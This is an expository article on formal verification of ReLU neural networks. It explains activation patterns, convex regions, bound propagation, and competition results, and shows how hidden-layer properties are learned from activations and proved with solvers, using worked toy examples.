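# Inferring and proving properties of a neural network's hidden layers, and using them in verification

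## Background: hidden layers and the verification of neural networks

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input of a given kind. Most of its proofs relate a network's inputs directly to its outputs. A smaller body of work examines the intermediate values computed in the network's hidden layers. Researchers look for rules such as "whenever these intermediate values lie in this range, the answer is 5", prove them with a solver, and then use a proved rule instead of analyzing all the later layers again.

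### Layers, neurons and scores

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes it as a kind of switch, where a ReLU neuron is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes a positive number through. The number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

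Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), and y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

On the input (3, 2) the activations are 1, 2 and 0, so the first two neurons are on, the third is off, and y = 3. This network always outputs the larger of its two inputs. Bollig compares it with a network of the same shape that has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is unclear what that network computes. Real networks are like the second one, but with thousands or millions of weights.

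A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs, for the digits 0 to 9 in order, so its answer is 5 if the sixth output is the largest.

Because each layer feeds only the next, we can split a network N at any hidden layer into a prefix P, which contains the layers up to and including that one, and a suffix S, which contains the layers after it. Then N(x) = S(P(x)). The output depends on x only through the activations P(x), so any property of S's output at given activations also holds for N's output on every input that produces those activations. All methods that use hidden-layer rules rely on this fact.

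### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a condition A on the input and a condition B on the output, called the postcondition. The property to verify is that N(x) satisfies B for every x that satisfies A. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the property holds. A counterexample is an input that satisfies A but whose output violates B. Solvers usually search for a counterexample, as Shmuel and Katz (2026) do in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

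Testing can find counterexamples but can almost never rule them out. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale picture can change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 375 digits, and a person could not tell them apart. Smarter tests, known as attacks, follow the gradient of the output towards a wrong answer. They find many failures quickly, but Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that these attacks search locally and often get stuck far from the worst input.

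Attacks can miss many counterexamples that a verifier finds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of the field's annual competition, which included 60 synthetic problems. In some of them, the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples from gradient attacks. A baseline tool that relies on such an attack for its search found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, found 45.

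### Why the problem is hard

Verification is difficult because each ReLU can either copy its input or output zero. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which linear programming can handle quickly. But condition A usually leaves the state of some neurons open, and each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so ten produce 1,024. At a millisecond per case, 20 undecided neurons take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. The aircraft networks described below have 300 neurons each and are considered small.

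Good algorithms avoid most of these cases most of the time, but no known algorithm always avoids them, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned random logical formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where each input stands for a true-or-false variable. The first output reaches 1 on a true-or-false assignment that satisfies the formula, and the second rises above zero whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was quick on every such network would also quickly solve the underlying logic problem, 3-SAT, for which no one has found a quick algorithm despite decades of work.

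### Complete solvers and bound propagation

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is the best-known early complete verifier for ReLU networks. It extended the simplex method of linear programming to handle ReLU constraints, and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Shmuel and Katz still build on its successor, Marabou, which followed in 2019.

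Most leading tools now use branch-and-bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe as a loop. A fast approximate method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. If not, the tool picks an undecided neuron, creates one subproblem where its input is negative and one where it is not, and repeats the process on each, forming a tree of subproblems. For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report tree sizes between 163 and 2,535, far below the worst case.

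The approximate method inside that loop is also a verifier by itself, sound but incomplete. It pushes a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer. At each layer it keeps a simple shape, called an abstract state, that is guaranteed to contain every activation vector the region can produce. The simplest shape is a box, which is one interval per neuron.

Bollig's network shows how a box loses precision. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], the first neuron receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−2, 2], and its output lies in [0, 2]. The box keeps that output interval but not the link between z and the output. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, yet the box allows anything up to 2. Linear bounds keep part of the link. When z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that line is (z + 2)/2, so at z = 0 it allows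 values up to 1. If z ranged over [1, 3] instead, the neuron's output would always equal z, and linear bounds would lose nothing. Linear bounds lose precision at the undecided neurons, which also cause the case explosion.

The second and third neurons each get the interval [0, 1], so the box method concludes that y is at most 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Linear bounds lower this to 2, but the true maximum is 1. Both methods would therefore return "unknown" for the postcondition "y is at most 1.5", even though it is true. The bound of 3 comes from the activation vector (2, 1, 0), which no input in the region produces, because the first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, and the second neuron is then off. Splitting on the state of the first neuron and the sign of x₂ gives a bound of 1 in all four cases, because y is then exactly x₁ or exactly x₂.

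Methods between these extremes balance the tightness of the bounds against the time needed to compute them. Shmuel and Katz added bounds that tie several neurons together, but only for a small selection of neurons. On digit classifiers, their version of Marabou solved 49% more queries than the unmodified version and ran 17% faster.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, a tool that placed well, and one from α,β-CROWN. They also note that many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones, so a verifier's answer may not match the deployed network's behavior in cases very close to the boundary.

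### What anyone can write down

Proving that a network does its task correctly requires a precise statement of what correct means, and for most tasks nobody has one. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to state precisely when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Albarghouthi makes the same point about translation.

ACAS Xu, the field's oldest test problem, is a set of 45 small networks that issue collision-avoidance advisories to aircraft. Each has five inputs that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, then 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, rather than the highest as is usual. ACAS Xu is popular partly because its inputs are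 physical quantities, so an engineer can write a rule about a whole range of encounters, such as requiring the network to advise a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. The standard set has ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, which gives 784 inputs and ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with 3,072 inputs. No one can express "a picture of a 7" as constraints on 784 pixels, so for images researchers prove local robustness instead. They take one picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, and ask whether the label stays the same under every such change. This property is easy to write down, and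 Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks.

The statement is also narrow. A typical ε for CIFAR-10 is 2/255, or two steps of brightness out of 255. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, trained specifically to make such proofs easy, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and that a verifier could prove the neighbourhood safe for 66.0%. For a network of the same design with ε at 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even if the verifier succeeded for every known picture, the proofs would cover only the surroundings of those pictures, and a new 7 in somebody else's handwriting would lie outside them.

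### What verifiers can handle

When Reluplex appeared, the ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and on four image benchmarks from the same competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
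|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but its 18 problems include some in which only a single pixel may change. The transformers are tiny, yet the tool fails on more than a third of their problems because attention involves harder nonlinear functions than ReLU. Another entrant, ACT, returned "proved" on all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution because the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark was unlikely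 to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The two residual-network benchmarks leave out pictures that can already be verified with a fast bound, so the tool's success rates on them are lower than they would be on ordinary test images.

The largest network size has not changed much lately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same range of network sizes a year earlier, with the same 138-million-parameter network at the top. Time remains the bottleneck for much smaller networks too. On six mid-sized image classifiers trained for provability, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per picture and left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided. On the worst of the six, it left 14% undecided.

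The shortage of statements worth proving and the shortage of time to prove them are both reasons to look inside the network. A late hidden layer holds the network's own representation of the picture. A condition on that layer, such as an activation pattern that fixes some neurons as on and others as off, may cover many 7s that no pixel constraint would group together. If the condition implies a postcondition, it is a layer property, and a verifier can prove it using only the suffix, which is smaller than the whole network. Showing that the inputs of interest satisfy the condition requires analysing the prefix. A verifier can attempt this for a small neighbourhood of one picture or a range of aircraft encounters, but not for "all pictures of a 7", because that set has no formal definition. For such a set, researchers have to count how many known 7s satisfy the condition instead.

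## Activation patterns and the inputs they describe

An activation pattern requires some of a network's neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) write it as two disjoint lists, one of neurons that must be on and one of neurons that must be off. An input satisfies the pattern if every listed neuron is in its required state when the network runs on that input. A pattern therefore describes a set of inputs, even though it lists only hidden neurons.

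The following toy network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores:

- First hidden layer: N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and N₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Second hidden layer: N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂) and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂)
- Scores: y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ and y₂ = −y₁

The network assigns an input to class 1 when y₁ > y₂ and to class 2 when y₁ < y₂. Because y₂ = −y₁, the sign of y₁ determines the class. Here are seven inputs and the activations they produce.

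| Input (x₁, x₂) | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | N₂₁ | N₂₂ | y₁ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | class 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | class 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | class 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | class 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

### Properties, support and minimal patterns

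The pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" is a property of the network for the postcondition y₁ > y₂, because every input that satisfies the pattern also satisfies the postcondition. On any such input, N₁₁ is some positive number a and N₁₂ is 0. Then N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5a) = 0.5a and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5a) = 0, so y₁ = 0.5a and y₂ = −0.5a. The pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on" is not a property for either class, because (1, 0) and (4, 3) both satisfy it but the network assigns them to different classes.

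The support of a pattern is the number or share of data points that satisfy it. In the table, "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" has a support of two. Support matters because a pattern can qualify as a property merely because no input satisfies it. For example, N₂₁ is on only if N₁₂ is less than 2.5 times N₁₁, and N₂₂ is on only if N₁₂ is more than 5 times N₁₁, so no input turns both on. The pattern "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ on" therefore implies any postcondition, even y₁ = 100, and is useless. Every input satisfies the empty pattern, which fixes no neuron, but that pattern implies only what holds for the whole input space.

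Fixing more neurons never invalidates a property, since fewer inputs then satisfy the pattern, but freeing neurons can. A property is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons breaks the implication. "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" is minimal because dropping the condition on N₁₂ would admit (4, 3), which is in class 2, and dropping the condition on N₁₁ would admit (−1, 0), which is a tie.

A minimal property is not always the smallest one, as Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. The input (1, −1) turns N₁₁ and N₂₁ on and N₁₂ and N₂₂ off, and this four-neuron pattern is a property for class 1. If we free the second layer, we get the minimal property "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". If we free everything except N₂₁, we get "N₂₁ on", which is also a minimal property for class 1 because N₂₂ is always off when N₂₁ is on. It fixes one fewer neuron than "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off"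 and has a support of three instead of two. The minimal property a search finds can therefore depend on the order in which it frees neurons.

Freeing neurons can greatly enlarge the set of inputs a pattern covers. Geng and colleagues tested this on a small classifier trained on breast cancer data, with four layers of 32 neurons. Their starting pattern for one of the two classes fixed 102 neurons and covered 81.4% of that class's test data. They freed neurons one at a time, keeping each change only if a verifier could still prove the property. The final pattern fixed 31 neurons and covered 95.35%, and by their rough estimate its region of input space was about 100,000 times larger. They estimated volume by expanding a box around one central data point until it left the region. The final pattern may not be minimal, because they left a neuron fixed whenever the verifier took more than five minutes.

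### When a pattern describes one convex region

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear programming can search convex sets bounded by flat faces without splitting into cases, which makes them easy to work with. Some activation patterns describe such sets. Divya Gopinath and colleagues published the relevant theorem in 2019, and their work later developed into the tool that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present in *Prophecy*.

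The theorem applies to patterns that are closed under feeding, meaning that whenever the pattern fixes a neuron, it also fixes every neuron in the layer below that feeds into it. The inputs that satisfy such a pattern form a single convex region, described exactly by one linear inequality per fixed neuron. A neuron fixed as on contributes W·x + b > 0, and one fixed as off contributes W·x + b ≤ 0, where W and b are constants that depend on the network's weights and the pattern.

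The proof goes up the network layer by layer. A first-layer neuron is ReLU(W·x + b), so fixing its state imposes one linear inequality on x. For a neuron in a later layer, suppose the claim holds for the neurons that feed into it. The pattern fixes whether each of those is on or off. Those that are off contribute 0, and those that are on contribute a linear function W·x + b, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Their weighted sum is also linear in x. So within the region described so far, the new neuron is a ReLU of a linear function of x, and fixing its state adds one more linear inequality. Each inequality describes a half-space, and the intersection of half-spaces is convex.

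In the toy network, the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on, N₂₁ off, N₂₂ off" is closed under feeding. Both first-layer neurons are on when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 0. The input to N₂₁ is then 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, and the input to N₂₂ is −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂. Both inputs must be at most 0 for N₂₁ and N₂₂ to be off. The four inequalities describe a thin wedge to the right of the origin, where x₂ lies between 3/7 and 2/3 of x₁. For example, the wedge contains the input (2, 1).

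The region is a wedge because the toy network has no biases. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that without biases the regions are cones, so multiplying an input by a positive number leaves its pattern unchanged. With biases, the regions are general polyhedra, which may be bounded on all sides.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a ReLU network as a union of such polyhedra, one for each pattern that fixes every neuron. Each polyhedron has its own linear formula, and two polyhedra meet only where some neuron's input is zero. Checking a linear postcondition on one polyhedron means determining whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. If a list in d variables has no solution, then some set of at most d + 1 of its inequalities is already contradictory, and that set serves as a short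 proof. A full pattern in an ACAS Xu network gives 300 inequalities, but because the network has five inputs, six inequalities are enough to prove that one advisory cannot beat another.

A closed pattern that implies a postcondition is thus an input property, because we can write it as a condition on the input alone. Its weakness is that it must fix many neurons. For example, to constrain one neuron in the fifth layer of a fully connected network, it must fix every neuron in the four layers below.

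### Patterns on a single hidden layer

A pattern that mentions only one hidden layer is much shorter and usually covers more inputs. It is still convex in that layer's values, because each condition requires one activation to be positive or to be zero. But it is not necessarily convex in the input space.

The inputs that satisfy "N₂₁ off, N₂₂ off" do not form a convex set. The table shows that (−1, 0) and (2, 1) satisfy the pattern, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) does not, because N₁₁ = 0 and N₁₂ = 1 there, so N₂₂ = 0.1 is on. The set consists of two wedges that touch only at the origin. One is the thin wedge found above, where both first-layer neurons are on. The other is the quarter of the plane to the left of the origin, where both are off.

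The inputs form pieces because the pattern leaves the first layer free. By the theorem, each of the four ways to fix that layer gives a closed pattern, whose inputs form a convex region. Two of these regions are empty here, and the other two are the pieces. In general, the inputs that satisfy a pattern on one layer form a union of convex regions, with at most one region for each combination of states in the earlier layers.

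Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, explain the same geometry through the boundaries where neurons switch. A first-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane. The boundary of a later neuron can bend, but only where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. In the toy network, N₂₁ switches along two half-lines from the origin, one through (7, 3) and one through (−1, −1), which meet at an angle of about 158 degrees. The inputs inside this angle turn N₂₁ on and form a convex set, even though the pattern "N₂₁ on" is not closed under feeding. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for convexity but not necessary. All other inputs turn N₂₁ off, and they do not form a convex set, because (7, 3) and (−4, −4) both turn it off while their midpoint (1.5, −0.5) turns it on.

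A pattern on the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network leaves 200 earlier neurons free, so there could be as many as 2²⁰⁰ pieces, a number with 61 digits. Most combinations never occur, though. In the toy network, only 6 of the 16 full patterns do. For randomly initialised networks with m neurons and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick estimate an average of at most about mⁿ/n! regions, and in their experiments training changed the count little. With 200 neurons and five inputs, the estimate is about 2.7 billion, far below 2²⁰⁰ but still too many to list. When a network has more inputs than neurons, as many image classifiers with small layers do, their bound is no better than 2ᵐ.

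The scattered shape is an advantage for images, because a pattern that includes many differently written 7s may have to cover distant regions of the input space. Geng and colleagues use this to build patterns for a whole class, as a later section describes.

A pattern can imply a class for every input without implying it for every activation vector. In the toy network, "N₂₁ on" implies class 1 for every input. But a verifier that analyses only the suffix has no information about which activation vectors the prefix can produce, so it must also consider N₂₁ = 1 and N₂₂ = 2. No input produces these values, but they would make y₁ = −1, and the verifier would report a counterexample. The longer pattern "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" implies class 1 for every activation vector, so the suffix is enough to prove it. A pattern that is minimal over inputs may therefore need extra conditions before a verifier can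 prove it as a layer property without the prefix.

### Thresholds, boxes and differences

Geng and colleagues list as a limitation that their method treats all values above zero as the same state, so it may fail to prove properties that depend on how large an activation is. The toy network has this problem at its first layer, where both neurons are on for (1, 0) and for (4, 3), so no on/off pattern on that layer can separate the two inputs.

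Gopinath and colleagues also let a condition compare a neuron with any number, as in "N₁₁ ≥ 1, N₁₂ ≤ 2". Under this condition, the input to N₂₁ is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the input to N₂₂ is at most −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the network's answer is class 1. The rule covers all three class 1 inputs in the table, while the on/off rule covers two. However, it misses some inputs that the on/off rule covers, such as (0.1, −0.1), where N₁₁ is 0.2 and so below the threshold. The on/off rule covers this input because it depends only on an input's direction from the origin. Like on/off patterns, threshold rules describe a convex region in the layer's space and a union of convex regions in the input space, but a person or a learning algorithm has to choose the thresholds.

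Gopinath and colleagues give examples of both kinds of rule for a digit classifier. An on/off rule for the digit 2 fixes the states of 15 of the 32 neurons in one layer. It covers 15.66% of the correctly classified training images of a 2, and it was right for 94.66% of the held-out images it matched. A rule for the digit 5 sets 12 thresholds on the next layer, which has 10 neurons. It covers 80.86% of the correctly classified training images of a 5, and it was right for every held-out image it matched. Because the two rules concern different digits and different layers, comparing them does not isolate the effect of thresholds.

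The condition can also be a box, which has one interval per neuron. The main advantage of boxes is speed. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether one set of activations lies inside another, which takes only two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200. Boxes are also related to patterns. If a neuron's interval before the ReLU lies entirely above zero, the neuron is on throughout the box, and if it lies entirely below zero, the neuron is off. If the interval crosses zero, the neuron can be on or off. Enlarging a box to cover more inputs tends to push more intervals across zero, which loosens the verifier's bounds until it can no longer prove anything about the box.

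Boxes also don't capture how neurons vary together. The two class 2 inputs in the table have first-layer activations (0, 1) and (1, 7), so a box built from them has N₁₁ between 0 and 1 and N₁₂ between 1 and 7. This box also contains (1, 1), the activation vector of the class 1 input (1, 0), so being in the box does not imply class 2.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, which studies a network from the carmaker Audi that takes a road image and outputs the car's next waypoint. Recording only the lowest and highest value of each neuron was often too loose for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the toy example, N₁₂ − N₁₁ ranges from 1 to 6 over the two class 2 inputs. Adding that condition to the box removes (1, 1), where the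 difference is 0, but keeps (1, 2), which also leads to class 1, so the tighter shape still does not imply class 2.

Differences work better for class 1. The condition "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ − N₁₁ ≤ 0" keeps the input to N₂₁ at 0.3·N₁₁ or more and the input to N₂₂ below zero, so it implies class 1. It covers all three class 1 inputs in the table, as well as (0.1, −0.1) and (10, 0), which the threshold rule misses. However, using differences means storing and checking more quantities. A layer of n neurons has n − 1 neighbouring pairs but n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, which is 19,900 for 200 neurons. Using only neighbouring pairs keeps the number small, but the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the useful pair may not be neighbours.

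### Choosing the layer

A postcondition usually has candidate properties at several layers, which differ in how many inputs they cover and how much analysis they replace. In the toy network, "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" covers two of the three class 1 inputs, and we can skip the whole second layer for any input known to satisfy it. "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" covers all three, but y₁ is N₂₁ − N₂₂, so the pattern almost restates that y₁ is positive. This property is trivial to prove, and checking whether an input satisfies it takes nearly as much work as computing the answer. The rule for the digit 5 in *Prophecy* is similar. Its layer has ten neurons, as many as there are digits, and the rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 while capping each of the other nine.

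Patterns in deeper layers tend to cover more inputs because a trained network discards differences that do not matter for its answer. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that the activation vectors of two similar-looking digits get closer together in later layers. Early layers still reflect individual pixels, so a pattern there separates images that a later layer would treat alike. Gopinath and colleagues recommend fully connected layers near the output, where they find most of the logic behind the network's decisions.

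The saving, by contrast, shrinks at later layers. Das and colleagues model every layer as taking the same time to analyse, so reaching a proved region after layer k of L saves a share (L − k)/L of the work. With seven layers, that is 71% after layer 2 and 14% after layer 6. The average saving is this share multiplied by the fraction of questions that land in a proved region. If 10% of questions did so at layer 2 and 90% at layer 6, the average savings would be 7% and 13%, before subtracting the time spent finding and checking the regions. If the fraction at layer 2 were 20% instead, that layer would save slightly more than layer 6, at 14%.

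A late layer may also lack the information that a condition needs. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect features of the road scene from the late layers of the Audi network. The classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the waypoint may not depend on that traffic, in which case the late layers need not retain information about it. A property that applies whenever there is a car in the next lane would then have to use an earlier layer, which leaves the verifier with a longer suffix to analyse.

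## Learning candidate properties and proving them

Each neuron in a layer can be on, off or free in a pattern, so a layer of 32 neurons has 3³² possible patterns, about 1.9 quadrillion. That is too many to check, so researchers need a way to pick a few that are likely to be properties. *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Taly and colleagues, 2019) describes two methods. Iterative relaxation starts from a single input and calls a solver at every step. Decision-tree learning finds candidates in recorded activations and calls the solver only at the end.

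### The solver query

Both methods check whether a pattern implies a postcondition by using a solver to search for an input that satisfies the pattern but violates the postcondition. If the postcondition is "the answer is 5", a classifier of the ten digits needs nine such queries, one for each rival digit. Each query searches for an input that satisfies the pattern and gives the rival a higher score than the digit 5.

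A counterexample refutes the property, and a proof that no counterexample exists establishes it, even for inputs outside any data set. If the solver runs out of time, the property remains undecided. With nine rival digits, the outcome can also be mixed. For example, the solver may prove the property against six digits and time out on the other three.

### Relaxing one input's pattern

Iterative relaxation looks for input properties, so it keeps the pattern closed under feeding at every step. It starts with an input whose output satisfies the postcondition and records the state of every neuron. The solver then checks whether this full pattern implies the postcondition.

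Sometimes even the full pattern does not guarantee the postcondition, because the boundary between two classes can run through the region that the pattern describes. In that case the method adds the postcondition to the pattern and stops. Within a full pattern the scores are linear functions of the input, so "5 scores higher than 3" is one more linear inequality, and the region stays convex.

If the full pattern implies the postcondition, the method removes the conditions on one layer at a time, starting with the last hidden layer and working back toward the input, with one solver call per layer. It stops at the first layer where this breaks the implication, which Gopinath and colleagues call the critical layer. It then restores that layer's conditions and tries to remove them one neuron at a time.

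In the toy network from the previous section, relaxation from the input (1, −1) frees the second layer and leaves the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". Freeing the first layer as well would leave the empty pattern. Any known class 2 input is a counterexample to that, so no solver call is needed. The first layer is therefore critical, and both of its conditions stay because the property is already minimal. The method makes four solver calls in total, one for the full pattern, one for freeing the second layer, and one for each neuron in the first layer.

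It needs at most one call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that is at most 56 calls.

One pass over the critical layer is enough because fixing more neurons never invalidates a property, which Geng and colleagues call monotonicity. If freeing a neuron breaks the property now, freeing it later would too, because the pattern would be looser still. A similar argument shows that the result is minimal among closed patterns. In a fully connected network, a closed pattern that frees any neuron below the critical layer must also free the whole critical layer, and the solver has already refuted a stricter pattern than that.

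Requiring the pattern to stay closed rules out some good properties. Relaxation removes conditions only from the top down, so it cannot reach the shorter property "N₂₁ on".

Geng and colleagues drop this requirement in Coarsen, the neuron-by-neuron search described in the previous section. Coarsen needs up to one call per neuron, which is slow for large networks, so their variant StochCoarsen tries freeing a random batch of neurons in each call. If the call succeeds, the batch stays free. If s neurons matter and each neuron stays fixed with probability e^(−1/s), then all s stay fixed with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Since nobody knows s in advance, the method adjusts the per-neuron probability as it runs to target the same 37% success rate.

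Random batches help more when fewer neurons matter. If 50 out of 10,000 do, this scheme takes about 720 calls on average instead of 10,000. The breast cancer pattern in the previous section shrank from 102 neurons to 31, and there the scheme would take about 100 calls, which saves nothing.

### Learning rules from recorded activations

Decision-tree learning avoids most of the solver calls by using data. We run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in the chosen layer are on, and label each input by whether its output satisfies the postcondition. A standard algorithm then learns a tree of yes-or-no questions about single neurons that predicts the label. Each path from the root to a leaf is a list of neuron states, and so is an activation pattern.

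In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues illustrated this with five inputs to a variant of the toy network. Its first hidden layer computes N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and N₁₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the rest of the network is unchanged.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | on | off | yes |
| (−1, −1) | off | on | no |
| (−3, 5) | on | off | yes |
| (−2, −2) | off | on | no |
| (2, 2) | on | off | yes |

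At each step, the algorithm picks the neuron whose state best separates the labels. A common measure is entropy, which is 0 when all labels in a group agree and 1 bit when two labels are equally common. The five rows start at 0.97 bits. Splitting on N₁₁ puts the three "yes" rows in one group and the two "no" rows in the other, so the entropy falls to 0 and the tree is finished after one split, giving the rule "N₁₁ on". Splitting on N₁₂ would work equally well. Gopinath and colleagues include both neurons in the rule, as "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", and the extra condition matters for the proof.

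On a real layer the tree is much larger, and some leaves contain inputs with different labels. The method discards these impure leaves because the data already contain a counterexample to their rules. It sorts the remaining leaves by support and sends the best-supported rules to the solver, with one check per rule. For a classifier, a single tree that predicts the class directly gives candidates for every class.

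Until a solver has checked a pure leaf's rule, we know only that no recorded input broke it. With a support of five, that is weak evidence, since a rule that fails on 45% of matching inputs would still pass five random tests 5% of the time. With a support of 100,000, a rule that fails on just 3 in 100,000 matching inputs would pass about as often. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this in both cases, because the algorithm chose its splits to make the leaves pure.

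Some uses don't need a proof. For example, a rule that is right 98% of the time may be accurate enough for stopping a network's computation early, which a later section covers. Learning properties also requires only activations, so it works on models far too large for a solver, such as the vision-language model CLIP.

### Tightening a candidate that fails

Suppose we give the solver the rule "N₁₁ on" and the layers after N₁₁, and ask for activations that satisfy the rule but lead to class 2. It could return N₁₁ = 1 and N₁₂ = 10. Then N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5 − 2) = 0 and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5 + 1) = 0.5, so y₁ = −0.5 and the network's output is class 2.

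Gopinath and colleagues respond to a counterexample by adding conditions to the rule. They look for other neurons in the layer whose state is the same on every data point that satisfies the rule, and they require those states too. In the example, N₁₂ is off in all three supporting rows, so the rule becomes "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". The solver can prove this, because N₂₁ is then half of N₁₁ and N₂₂ is 0. The new rule has the same support as the old one, since all the supporting data points already meet the added conditions.

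If the proof still fails, they choose one supporting data point and fix every neuron in the layer to its state on that point. This can greatly reduce the support, because only data points with the same states across the whole layer still qualify. If that also fails, they give up on the candidate.

### Real inputs and arbitrary activations

No input produces the counterexample N₁₁ = 1, N₁₂ = 10, because the two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and its negative. As with "N₂₁ on" in the previous section, the rule was true for every input, but the solver refuted a stronger statement.

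With P for the prefix and S for the suffix, "the pattern implies B" can mean either of these:

- For every input x, if P(x) satisfies the pattern, then S(P(x)) satisfies B.
- For every vector v of non-negative activations, if v satisfies the pattern, then S(v) satisfies B.

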